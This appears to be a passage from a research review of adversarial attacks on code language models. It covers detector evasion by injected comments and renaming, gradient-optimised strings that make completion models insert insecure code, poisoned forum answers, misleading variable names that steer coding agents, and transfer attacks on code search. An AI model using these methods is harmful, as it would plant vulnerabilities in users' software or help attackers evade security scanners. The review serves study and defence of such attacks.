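An attacker may not need optimisation. Adding a comment that contained a "benign" answer in the detector's output format worked on 55 to 99 per cent of detections, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues exclude this attack from their main results because it exploits how the detector follows instructions rather than how it analyses code, although that distinction would matter little to someone trying to evade a scanner.

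Most of the figures come from a single run. Sun and colleagues repeated only the direct renaming attack, with three different sets of ten functions. The success rate averaged 80.7 per cent on CodeAstra, 31.1 on Llama and 17.6 on StarCoder2, with standard deviations of 9.1, 11.3 and 6.8 points. The table's figure of 43.5 per cent for Llama was high by chance, and the average of 31.1 is slightly below the success rate of the transferred name. Differences of ten points elsewhere in the table may also be due to chance, but the gap between 13.2 and 91.5 per cent is far too large for that.

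Two other checks suggest that the strings don't depend on one exact setup. When Sun and colleagues reworded the question to a detector without re-optimising the strings, the `#ifdef` and comment variants still succeeded on more than 97 per cent of detections. Making GPT-4o's answers more random lowered combined success only slightly, from 87.0 to 85.2 per cent.

### Whether the edited code still does the same thing

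Most functions in the test set don't compile by themselves because they rely on definitions from the rest of their project. Sun and colleagues therefore used Tree-sitter, a parser that can read incomplete code, to check whether each edit added new syntax errors. At least 98 per cent of renamed functions passed, as did at least 99 per cent of functions with any other type of edit.

Among the functions that compiled originally, adding comments, preprocessor text or dead branches caused no compilation failures. Renaming left 90.9 per cent compilable, and Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to clashes with standard names such as `size_t`. But a gibberish replacement name is unlikely to match a standard one, so the more likely cause is the replacement step. Their appendix gives this step as a plain text substitution, although they describe the renaming elsewhere as respecting scope.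 Renaming `size` by plain text substitution would also alter `size_t`.

If their software worked this way, some faulty renamings may also have passed the compiler. Replacing `len` would also alter a call to `get_len()`, and because the team had switched off the compiler's warning about undeclared functions, the edited code would pass the check while calling a function that doesn't exist. Only running the programs would have revealed this, and the team didn't run them. This matters for renaming, but much less for comments, which can't change what a program does.

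The tests also cover a language model working alone, whereas a team might combine it with a conventional analysis tool or a human reviewer. Sun and colleagues note that a style checker could reject the odd-looking names. They tested only C and C++.

### Other detectors trained for the task

Training a model to find vulnerabilities does not necessarily teach it what makes code vulnerable. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-8B, was trained on vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones, and it wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the harmless functions in a similar test. When the harmless functions in the test were instead repaired versions of vulnerable ones, it flagged 94 per cent. It had apparently learned which kinds of function tend to have flaws, but not how to recognise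 the flaws themselves. The models also did worse when Huang and colleagues renamed functions and parameters at random or added dead code and comments. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced these problems, but they then missed more real vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability detector can do quite well without variable names and still be easy to fool with a carefully chosen one. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced all variable names and strings with neutral labels such as `VAR0`. The balanced accuracy of their trained detectors (the average of the detection rates for vulnerable and harmless functions) fell by only 1 per cent on average. This small drop is consistent with the success of renaming attacks, partly because of how balanced accuracy is calculated. The detectors missed more vulnerabilities but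 also raised fewer false alarms, which partly offset the misses in the average, although only the misses help an attacker. An optimised name can also add a misleading clue, whereas a neutral label only removes one.

Structural edits lowered performance more in the same study. Reversing a condition and swapping its two branches reduced it by 15.8 per cent on average. UniXcoder, a small model whose early training included matching different forms of the same code, lost only 0.1 per cent across four kinds of structural edit.

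### Agents that have to prove the flaw

Neither team used gradients, and neither did Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), who tested much newer models in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. They reverse the usual roles by making the person who edits the code a defender, who wants to hide flaws from attackers' AI agents until somebody can repair them. An agent succeeds only if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the repaired version, so getting it to write the wrong label does not by itself change the result.

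Even so, simple edits reduced detection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in 63.3 per cent of attempts on the original code, but in only 30.0 per cent after renaming and 46.7 per cent after dead code was inserted. The new names, which another language model chose to fit the surrounding code, misled the agent more than names from a fixed rule did. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, six artificial edits of this kind lowered average success from 32.8 to 26.9 per cent. Edits modelled on programmers' everyday restructuring, such as moving shared code into a helper function, lowered it to 19.1 per cent. Claude Mythos 5.2, among the strongest models on the original code, lost more than half of its successes after these everyday edits.

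Renaming was also comparatively easy to undo. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol which edit they had made and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw. The model regained 25.9 percentage points on the artificial edits but only 3.5 on the everyday ones.

The main test appears to use only ten programs, with three attempts at each, and Zhu and colleagues picked programs that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve. That model showed a similar drop, from 66.7 to 36.6 per cent, on eight more programs chosen at random. A bigger reservation is that Zhu and colleagues let the agents read the source code but not compile or run it. A human analyst would normally run the program to check whether a suspicious input really crashes it.

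## Gradient attacks on models that write code

An attacker only has to change one label to fool a vulnerability detector, but a model that completes or writes programs may produce hundreds of tokens. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a piece of code, such as a call that uses weak encryption, and raises the probability that the model writes it. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker lowers the probability of correct code. In both cases, the attacker edits the context, which is whatever the model reads before it writes, such as the current file, another file in the project, a task description or an answer that a coding assistant found on the web.

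### The loss for a sequence

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Let x′ be the edited context and t₁ to tₙ the tokens that the attacker wants. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the loss is

$$J=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid x',t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

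The attacker can compute all n terms in one forward pass by feeding the target code to the model after the context. A backward pass then gives the gradient for every context token the attacker may change, and a search such as GCG can use these gradients to find replacement tokens. For a non-targeted attack, the attacker puts the correct code into the formula and raises the loss.

Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier tokens of the sequence. Suppose some Python code ends in `last = items[`. The correct completion is `-1]`, and the attacker wants `len(items)]`, which reads one place past the end of the list. Here are invented probabilities for two edited contexts:

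| Context | `len` | `(items` after `len` | `)]` after both | Whole sequence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.018 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.294 | 1.2 |

In context A, the model nearly always starts with `-`, then writes `1]`. It hardly ever writes `len`, though if it did, it would almost certainly continue with the rest of the attacker's code. In context B, the model is less certain of the later tokens, but the attack succeeds 29 per cent of the time.

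The first token matters even more under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token. Context B then succeeds every time. If the attacker improves context A until `len` has a probability of 0.45, the loss falls to 0.9, which is lower than for B. But if `-` still has a probability of 0.50, the model writes `-1]` and the attack fails every time.

### Planting one line in a completion

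*TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), short for "target-specific prompt injection attack", used a sequence loss to make models insert chosen insecure code at a chosen place. The attacker hides a 12-token string in a comment in a package or file that the victim's project will include. To compute the string, the attacker builds a practice program with the necessary imports, some unrelated code as noise, and the unfinished line that the target code should follow. The search goes through the string one position at a time, tests the 400 tokens ranked highest by the gradient, and keeps a replacement only if the loss falls. It stops when a full pass changes nothing.

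The team tried 13 objectives, including an easily broken encryption mode and ten classes of weakness that criminals are known to exploit. Some objectives apply only to certain languages, so there were 31 cases across C/C++, Python and Java. An attack succeeded only if the completion did the same thing as the target code and appeared in the right position.

| Model | No attack | Hand-written comment | Adapted GCG | TPIA |
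|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 2B | 12.2 | 18.3 | 44.6 | 82.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 8.4 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 86.6 |
| CodeGeeX2 6B | 15.0 | 11.2 | 41.9 | 84.9 |

*Average attack success rate in per cent.*

TPIA did about twice as well as GCG with a string of the same length, but only partly because it uses gradients better. Two of the 12 tokens in TPIA's string are keywords copied from the target code or the unfinished line, so the string partly spells out what the attacker wants. Without keywords, the attack struggled to reach an 80 per cent success rate even when the search tested 600 tokens per position.

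The other change was to give extra weight to the first one or two target tokens. On one hard case, a destructive command unrelated to the surrounding code, the attack without this weighting succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, even when its loss was lower than that of the weighted attack.

The loss function may have caused some of this trouble. As printed, it sums log(1 − p) over the target tokens instead of −log p. Minimising either one raises the tokens' probabilities, but log(1 − p) becomes very negative for tokens that are already nearly certain. In the example above, this loss is −6.0 for context A and −3.3 for context B, so the attacker would choose A, which almost always fails. The extra weight doesn't reverse that order. The ordinary sequence loss ranks the two contexts correctly, and testing TPIA with it would be worthwhile.

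Removing comments would not stop the attack. When Yang and colleagues put the string in a variable assignment or in text that the program prints, success fell by only about 6 to 15 percentage points.

### Poisoned answers to programming questions

Some coding assistants search the web for help with questions they can't answer alone. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who posts a correct answer to such a question and adds an optimised string in a comment. The attacker wants the assistant to repeat the posted code with one small mistake, such as copying one element too many into a buffer. This is an easier target than most because the model only has to get one detail wrong in code it is copying.

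An attacker doesn't know how the user will phrase the question or what instructions the assistant adds, so the search starts with one fixed prompt but then uses three randomly assembled prompts at a time, until all three produce the flaw. The search took 179 rounds on average, and the finished strings were about 33 tokens long.

The test used 35 questions from Stack Overflow and five types of flaw, including buffer overflows, missing checks and infinite loops. The attack software checked for the flaw by comparing the lines of the model's answer with the correct code. The attack succeeded on 77.1 per cent of the questions with Llama 2 7B, 80.0 with Mistral 7B, 94.3 with CodeLlama 7B and 85.7 with StarChat2 15B. It worked less often on the general-purpose models, Llama 2 and Mistral, partly because they sometimes answered in prose without any code.

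Zeng and colleagues then tried the strings in a working assistant, which they directed to local copies of the poisoned answers. They report success rates of 82.1 per cent with Mistral and 69.7 per cent with CodeLlama. These percentages fit 23 of the 28 strings that had worked in the first test with Mistral, and 23 of the 33 that had worked with CodeLlama. Over all 35 questions, the rate is 66 per cent for both models. The higher figures still apply to an attacker who tests each string first and posts only those that work.

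On Mistral, the attack succeeded on only 11.4 per cent of the questions when the string had to be a variable name, against 80.0 per cent in a comment. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the rules for variable names, which exclude many tokens. A more specific reason is that their search starts from a string containing the difference between the correct and the faulty code, such as `+ 1`, which a variable name cannot contain. They did not test this hint with only random symbols around it, so it is hard to tell how much the gradient search added.

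### Making correct code less likely

A task usually has many correct solutions, which is a problem for a non-targeted attacker. In the example, lowering the probability of `-1]` may only lead the model to write `len(items) - 1]`, which is also correct. A high loss on one reference solution therefore doesn't mean that the model now writes faulty code. The attacker can check by running the code on tests, but pass-or-fail results provide no gradient to follow.

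*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) describes a 2023 attack by Zhu and Zhang on GPT-2 as it wrote Python. The attack used a loss over the output tokens to change words in the task description, with the overlap between the old and new programs as its stopping criterion. It changed 1.8 words on average and had a success rate of 65 per cent. But by the definition Paul and colleagues give, an attack succeeds if the resulting program passes at least one test, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect. The success rate is therefore poor evidence that the attack breaks programs.

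A change of 1.8 words is not remarkable either. When Paul and colleagues replaced words in task descriptions with near-synonyms, without using gradients, the models typically began to write incorrect programs after two or three replacements.

An attack can also use gradients only to choose where to edit a program. *AdvPro*, the attack in *Attribution guided Adversarial Code Prompt Generation for Code Completion Models*, uses them to find the places that matter most to the model, then applies one of 14 behaviour-preserving edits there. Across 13 completion models, the paper reports an increase of 69.6 per cent over ALERT, an earlier attack.

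### Why there are so few gradient studies

Paul and colleagues call the attack on GPT-2 perhaps the only white-box study of how robust code generation is. Their description leaves out the two targeted attacks above, but there is less evidence for code generators than for classifiers. The largest generator in these white-box tests had 15 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest vulnerability detector, and all the attacked models date from 2024 or earlier.

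Computing time is one reason not to judge candidates by the code the model writes in response to them. DAMP found a variable name in a few seconds, while TPIA needed two to three hours on a graphics card to compute one string for a model with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Judging candidates by the resulting code would take far longer. One pass over TPIA's ten optimised tokens, with 400 candidates for each, takes 4,000 forward passes. If the model wrote a 400-token program for every candidate, it would have to generate 1.6 million tokens, and the attacker would then have to run 4,000 programs.

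Targeted attacks avoid this by computing the loss only on the line the attacker wants. In the forum attack, answers averaged about 370 to 550 tokens. The measure of success covered only the planted flaw and not whether the rest of the program still worked, which matters because a developer is unlikely to keep code that fails immediately.

Attackers can also succeed without gradients. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues raised the rate of insecure completions by more than 50 per cent for less than 10 dollars, while the code kept working. Other teams ask a language model to write the misleading text. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024), this model adds a suffix to the task, and in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), it rewrites comments and other context while the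 tests stay the same.

### Misleading names chosen by an agent

The clearest evidence that variable names can steer a code generator also comes from an attack without gradients. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent choose the names. They took Python files from popular projects, removed the lines that security scanners had flagged, and had agents fill the gaps. They kept a file only if none of ten completions contained the target weakness. The attacking agent then renamed variables, functions and parameters to suggest, for instance, that some data was already trusted. After each round of renaming, a fresh session completed the file. If a scanner found the target weakness in the result, the attacking agent kept the renamed, still incomplete file to use in the attack. Otherwise it tried again, up to ten times.

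A victim agent later completed the bait in response to an ordinary request. The attack counted as a success if either the Bandit or Semgrep scanner reported the targeted weakness with at least medium severity. The four possible weaknesses were command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and unsafe loading of stored data. All six agents in the main test ran on Qwen-3.5-27B.

| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | NameTrap |
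|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| Claude Code | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 7.1 | 24.7 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Aider | 8.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenHands | 1.3 | 10.4 | 23.4 |
| Average | 6.6 | 11.8 | 31.1 |

*Attack success rate in per cent of the completions that the scanners could analyse.*

The meaning of the names evidently matters, since random names disturb the original code at least as much but do much less harm. This may also help explain why optimised gibberish worked so badly as a variable name in the forum attack, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. The result doesn't show how well a gradient search for names would work on these agents, but somebody could test this because Qwen's weights are public.

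The gap between 31.1 and 11.8 per cent probably overstates the effect of the names' meaning somewhat, because NameTrap's names had already worked once in a trial completion. Chang and colleagues describe no such selection for the random or neutral names. The unaltered files score zero because the team chose files that showed no weakness in ten trials. A file that leads to the weakness in 5 per cent of completions has a 60 per cent chance of passing that test, so some of the 6.6 per cent for neutral names may be unrelated to renaming. The results also rely on scanner warnings, which are weaker evidence than working exploits.

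Results varied widely with the model and the agent software. In a larger test with ten models and three agents, the average success rate was 22.3 per cent. Gemma-4-31B wrote the weakness the attacker wanted in 75.0 per cent of attempts with OpenCode but in only 11.8 per cent with Codex. The samples were small, with just 67 usable files from the attack on OpenCode across all ten models. Most of the models were open ones or the cheaper versions of commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models.

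Telling the agent to avoid security weaknesses lowered the attack's average success rate only from 22.3 to 19.2 per cent, and the rate rose in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and agent. Seven security analysers found none of the attacker's intended weaknesses in the bait files, because these appear only when the victim's agent writes the missing lines. A scan has to cover the finished code to find them.

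## Attacks built on one model and used on another

Attackers can't compute gradients on a model whose weights are secret, but they can optimise code against an open surrogate model and then try it on the secret one. If the code fools both models, the attack transfers. Sun and colleagues fooled GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini this way.

An attacker without a suitable open model may be able to make one. Yefet and colleagues point to earlier work in which the attacker sends many inputs to the closed model, trains an imitation on its answers, computes adversarial examples on the imitation and tries them on the original.

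Edits can also transfer between programs. If a name misleads the model about almost any method, an attacker has to compute it only once.

### Names that work in several programs

Yefet and colleagues found a few such names for code2vec. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` to a method that reverses an array made the model predict "sort" with 100 per cent probability, and adding it to a method that looks up an element's position had the same effect. The name `upperhexdigits` made the model predict "escape" in two programs, once as an unused variable in the sorting method and once as the loop variable of a method that searches a collection.

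Introsort is a sorting algorithm, and code that escapes special characters often uses hexadecimal digits. Code2vec had probably seen variable names that refer to these almost only in methods labeled as sorting or escaping, which would explain why the names work in such different code.

Most of the adversarial names that DAMP computed worked only in the program they were computed for. Yefet and colleagues also found no significant evidence of transfer between models trained on the same data, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, but they published no figures for this and left the question open. The test was hard because DAMP rarely fooled GNN-FiLM, so there were few working examples to transfer.

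### Early tests on commercial models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, reused the smoothed attack of Srikant and colleagues with up to five sites. They computed edits to 1,000 Python functions on a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters, then had much larger models choose each function's name from a list of 500.

The edits made the small model wrong on 44.8 per cent of the functions. The rates were 29.5 per cent for GPT-3.5, 25.1 for Claude Instant 1, 23.0 for Claude 2 and 21.0 for GPT-4, each measured on the functions that the model had named correctly before the edits.

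These rates look high for an attack that used no information about the larger models, but it is unclear how much the gradient contributed, because Zhang and colleagues report no test with random edits of the same kinds. Clutter alone may have caused some of the errors, since the edits added print statements and dead branches to code that already lacked indentation, which is the form the small model reads.

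### Choosing names for a search query

The most detailed study of transfer between code models is about code search. A search model turns the query and each piece of code into vectors and ranks the code by its similarity to the query. Wang and colleagues rename the identifiers in a piece of code to raise its similarity to an unrelated query.

In one example, the query was "fastest way to load data", and the code was a method called `write_fits`, which saves a table to a file. The attack renamed the method `load_fast` and changed its variables. The similarity between the query and the code rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the surrogate, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times as large.

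To score a replacement t′ for a token t in an identifier, they use DAMP's estimate (the change in embedding times the summed gradients), with similarity in place of the loss. They call this score the influence. A second term favours tokens whose embedding e lies close to that of some token q of the query Q:

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t'}\Big[\text{influence}(t,t')+\alpha\max_{q\in Q}\,e_q\cdot e_{t'}\Big]$$

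The weight α is 0.1. Suppose `zx` has an influence of 0.55 and `loader` has 0.40, while their dot products with the nearest query token are 0.5 and 3. The totals are 0.60 and 0.70, so the attack picks `loader`, although the gradient alone favours `zx`. (The numbers are invented.)

Not every token is allowed:

- **Consistency:** every occurrence of an identifier gets the same new name. This takes some care because a tokenizer may attach neighbouring characters to a name. OASIS, the other surrogate, reads `query` as `(query` in one place and as `query` with a leading space in another, so each replacement token must begin with the same extra character.
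- **Uniqueness:** different identifiers get different new names. The attack uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items so that the total score is as high as possible, to give each old token its own replacement.
- **Style:** a replacement must have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the original, and underscores that stand alone as separators stay in place.

The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the version with the highest similarity on the surrogate, or the original code if no version beats it. Attacking one example takes about three seconds on a graphics processor. A parser checks that the result has the same syntax tree as the original. The attack also renames functions, which code elsewhere may call by their old names, so an unchanged tree does not prove that the code still does the same thing, although Wang and colleagues treat it as proof.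 An attacker who plants a self-contained file avoids this problem.

### How much the similarity rises

Wang and colleagues tested 10,000 query-code pairs from CosQA, a Python data set, and 10,000 from CLARC, which contains C++. They computed names on CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) and OASIS (1.5 billion), and also tested them on Nomic-embed-code (7 billion) and Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. The similarity between query and code rose for more than 95 per cent of pairs in every combination except C++ pairs with names computed on OASIS and tested on CodeT5+, where it rose for 93.6 per cent.

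A rise in similarity can be too small to matter, though. Comparing it with the gap between a query's average similarity to the correct code and to irrelevant code can help show whether it matters, since an attacked snippet has to close most of that gap to compete.

| Tested model | Python, gap | Python, rise | C++, gap | C++, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 33.6 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
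| OASIS | 21.4 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.8 | 39.3 | 48.3 | 24.7 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 33.9 | 14.0 |

*Similarity multiplied by 100, with names computed on CodeT5+.*

On Python, the average rise closes at least 80 per cent of the gap on every model. On C++, it closes only 41 to 51 per cent on the three models the attacker had not used.

The names computed on CodeT5+ worked better on OASIS than names computed on OASIS itself. The latter raised OASIS's similarity on Python by only 13.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that OASIS gains less because its similarity scores lie closer together and its developers trained it for robustness. Neither reason explains why names computed on another model work better. The search on OASIS itself evidently missed good solutions, as happened with some of the strings for vulnerability detectors.

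The rise on the surrogate also helps predict the rise on other models. On Python, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.64 for names computed on CodeT5+ and 0.76 to 0.88 for names computed on OASIS. An attacker can therefore pick the most promising files without querying the target. OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 have almost identical tokenizers, which may be one reason OASIS predicts the other two so well. Names computed on CodeT5+ also transferred, even though its vocabulary is different and much smaller.

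### What happens to the search results

Mean reciprocal rank measures how high the correct snippet appears, averaged over all queries. A query scores 100 if the correct snippet comes first, 50 if second and 33.3 if third. For each query, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the irrelevant candidates with versions attacked for that query, using names computed on CodeT5+.

| Model | Python, no attack | Python, 1% attacked | Python, 10% attacked | C++, no attack | C++, 10% attacked |
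|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1 | 20.5 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 2.2 |
| OASIS | 80.6 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 | 31.8 | 6.0 | 86.2 | 56.0 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.1 | 43.2 | 9.5 | 86.9 | 61.3 |

*Mean reciprocal rank.*

The effects on Python are large, but each query had its own pool of 500 candidates, about 50 of them tailored to that query. Doing the same for all 500 queries in one shared collection would take about 25,000 planted snippets. The table therefore applies to an attacker targeting a single query, who can already do a great deal of damage with five snippets (1 per cent of the pool).

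Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on a shared collection of 500 snippets, using 20 queries and one attacked snippet per query, so that 4 per cent of the collection was attacked. Mean reciprocal rank fell from 78.9 to 67.0 on OASIS, from 81.2 to 66.8 on Nomic-embed-code, and from 79 to 41 on CodeT5+. On OASIS and Nomic-embed-code, the correct snippet was in the top five as often as before. When they optimised each attacked snippet for two or four queries at once, mean reciprocal rank on these two models fell by only 4 to 6 points.

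Even the smaller drop could be enough for an attacker who only wants a planted file to appear first. Pushing the correct snippet from first place to second lowers a query's score by 50 points, so an average drop of 14.4 points is equivalent to this happening on about six of the 20 queries. This is a rough estimate from a very small test.

Rewording the query gave little protection on Python. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the queries so that 41 per cent of the tokens were new. The rise on Voyage-code-3 was then 25.2, compared with 27.1 for the original wording. Paraphrasing weakened the attack more on C++, at least on Nomic-embed-code, where the rise was 17.4 instead of 24.7.

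### Language models that read the candidates

Unlike a search model, which compares vectors, a language model can read the code before it chooses. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro a detailed description of a function and a set of candidates that included the right one. They replaced two of the wrong candidates with versions modified by an attack built on CodeT5+.

Attacks built on a surrogate with only 110 million parameters misled both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro about what code did, even though the code itself made this clear. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 96 to 81 per cent on Python and from 92 to 70 per cent on C++. Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell from 95 to 79 per cent on Python and from 92 to 72 per cent on C++. The drops on Java, Rust and TypeScript ranged from 14 to 21 percentage points.

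### What the gradient and the query words contribute

To see which parts of the attack matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of the attack | Rise on CodeT5+ | Rise on Nomic-embed-code | GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.9 | 39.3 | 81 |
| Without the gradient | 30.9 | 35.4 | 87 |
| Without the query term | 30.9 | 22.7 | 89 |
| Without the style filter | 39.5 | 40.0 | 93 |

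*The rises are similarity times 100 on CosQA. Accuracy is in per cent on Python, and was 96 without an attack.*

Removing the gradient weakens the attack on the surrogate as much as removing the query term does, but it matters much less on Nomic-embed-code. Without the gradient, the attack mostly copies words from the query into the code, yet it keeps 90 per cent of its effect on Nomic-embed-code, compared with 58 per cent without the query term. An attacker can therefore get most of the transferred effect without computing a gradient.

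The style filter makes almost no difference to the search models but matters more than anything else for GPT-5.4-mini. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the incoherent names the attack produces without the filter, which are less convincing to a language model.

The full attack was also compared with two older ones on 1,000 Python pairs. DAMP, applied directly to OASIS, raised the similarity by 10.5 in 81 minutes, while names transferred from CodeT5+ raised it by 18.7 in 47 minutes. CodeAttack, which queries a model repeatedly to find the tokens it is most sensitive to, raised the similarity on Voyage-code-3 by 5.2 after 10.8 million calls. The transferred names raised it by 28.0 with 1,000 calls, one per pair.

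The attack does save calls, but the comparison of strength is less fair because DAMP and CodeAttack come from classification and neither was designed to exploit the words of a query. Wang and colleagues adapted both to code search but don't say how many names the adapted DAMP could change.

### Why the results of 2019 and 2026 differ

One possible reason is that the tasks differ. In code search, any rise in similarity counts as a gain, and a moderate one may move a snippet up the ranking, whereas DAMP has to change a label. If a name raises the probability of the wrong answer from 1 to 30 per cent on a second model, the attack has partly transferred but still counts as a failure.

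Wang and colleagues computed names with DAMP on OASIS and tested them on other search models, where the similarity rose by 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code, 12.7 on Voyage-code-3 and 10.8 on CodeT5+. DAMP's way of choosing names therefore doesn't prevent transfer. But the experiment changed both the models and the task, so it doesn't show which change made the difference.

Other studies suggest that how well an attack transfers depends on the task. When Sun and colleagues used variable names to change a detector's label, the names transferred poorly even from one size of Qwen2.5-Coder to another.

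Attacks on ordinary text retrieval, by contrast, transfer fairly well. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), passages optimised on one search model reached the top ten results on five others in an average of 64.7 per cent of cases. The highest rate was 72.8 per cent, on a model with a similar architecture to the surrogate. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack that poisons the programming manuals a code generator retrieves before it writes. This attack also weakened with a different search model, but sometimes still succeeded.

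Wang and colleagues suspect that models share weaknesses because their training data overlaps. They couldn't test this, because few of the models' developers disclose their training data. Yefet and colleagues saw no clear transfer of attacks between GNN-FiLM and GGNN, which were trained on the same data, so overlap alone can't be enough.

Shared words are the best-supported explanation. In one C++ example, the code reverses a sequence of bytes, while the query describes copying the content of one string reference to another by direct assignment. The attack renamed `s`, `len`, `ix` and `t` to `reference`, `content`, `assignment` and `output`, which all occur in the query. Any model that matches code to queries partly by vocabulary will respond to such names, whatever its weights are. The paraphrasing test is compatible with this explanation, because more than half of the tokens in the reworded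 queries were kept from the originals.

DAMP's attack on the graph networks built names like `scsqbhj` letter by letter. Any effect those letters had probably depended on one network's weights rather than on anything other models share. The names that worked across programs, `introsorter` and `upperhexdigits`, are made of real words obviously related to the prediction.

Without the query term, the attack still raised similarity on Nomic-embed-code by 22.7, so word overlap doesn't explain all of the transfer. Some of this increase may also come from query words, because the gradient often ranks them highly by itself. Nobody has yet run the attack with all query words forbidden, which would show how much transfer remains.

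### Do models share weak places or weak spots for certain edits?

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, looked for weaknesses that several code models share. Their attack inserts dead branches, loops that never run, unused variables or functions, comments and empty print statements, and learns which ones work by trial and error, without using gradients.

The places where an edit had the most effect differed almost completely between models. Over 100 code samples, the correlation was below 0.1 for most pairs. If that holds more generally, choosing edit sites with a surrogate model's gradients, as Srikant and colleagues do, may help little against another model. The kinds of edit that worked were more consistent across models. Dead branches and loops that never run worked on all three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder).

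Li and Tang found little benefit in using a record of edits that had succeeded against two models to attack a third model's defect detection. The average success rate changed by between −0.6 and +0.5 percentage points.

Li and Tang also tried the altered code on larger language models and report success rates of up to 64.6 per cent on CodeLlama 7B, but only 3 to 10 per cent on StarCoder. These models had a different task from the ones the attack was built on. They were shown the original and altered code and asked whether the two were equivalent, ignoring comments and code that never runs. The right answer was always yes, so a model that answered yes to everything would have looked perfectly robust. StarCoder's low rates are therefore weak evidence that it can recognise equivalent code despite the edits.

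## Attacks without gradients and the search for natural-looking names

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still rename a variable, run the model and see whether its confidence in the right answer fell. Many models report a probability with each label, which helps the attacker tell an edit that nearly changed the answer from one that didn't help. This approach takes more runs of the model than a gradient-based attack.

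### Random names and a rule for keeping them

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, built an attack called MHM on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way of exploring possibilities at random while favouring good ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the program's own variables or functions at random.
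2. Pick a random new name that the program does not already use.
3. Rename it everywhere and run the model.
4. Keep the new name with probability min(1, α).

If p is the probability of the right answer before the renaming and p′ the probability after it, then

$$\alpha=\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

When the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, α is 2 and the attack always keeps the name. When it rises to 0.95, α is 0.5, so the attack keeps the name half the time even though the probability moved in the wrong direction. Accepting some bad steps lets the search continue when no single change would lower the probability.

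MHM needs output probabilities but no gradients, so it is a black-box attack. Asgari and colleagues classify it as a sampling method but also describe a later extension that uses gradients to choose names. Comparing results for "MHM" therefore requires knowing which version each team ran.

Zhang and colleagues used MHM to attack two networks that classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming exercises they solve. MHM fooled an LSTM, which reads the program token by token, on 71.3 per cent of 1,000 correctly classified programs. It fooled ASTNN, which works on syntax trees, on 92.1 per cent, although ASTNN was the more accurate network. An attack designed for ordinary text changed the LSTM's answer more often, but only 11 per cent of its successful edits left the code valid.

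### Names proposed by a language model

MHM can choose names that look out of place. In one C function, it renamed a pointer from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, which was designed to find names that fit. ALERT renamed the same pointer to `queue`.

ALERT hides a variable name and asks a pretrained model such as CodeBERT to fill the gap, one fragment at a time. It ranks the suggestions by how close their embeddings are to the original name's and keeps the top 30 for each occurrence. The attack then decides which variable to rename first. It replaces each occurrence i with an "unknown" marker and adds up the losses in confidence:

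$$\text{importance}=\sum_i\big[p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{-i})\big]$$

Yang and colleagues compare this score to a gradient. The score shows how much the model relies on the old name, but not which new name would do the most damage.

A greedy search starts with the most important variable and tries its candidate names. If none changes the prediction, the search keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next variable. If the greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm takes over. It combines parts of two sets of renamings or changes one name at random, and keeps the sets that lower confidence most.

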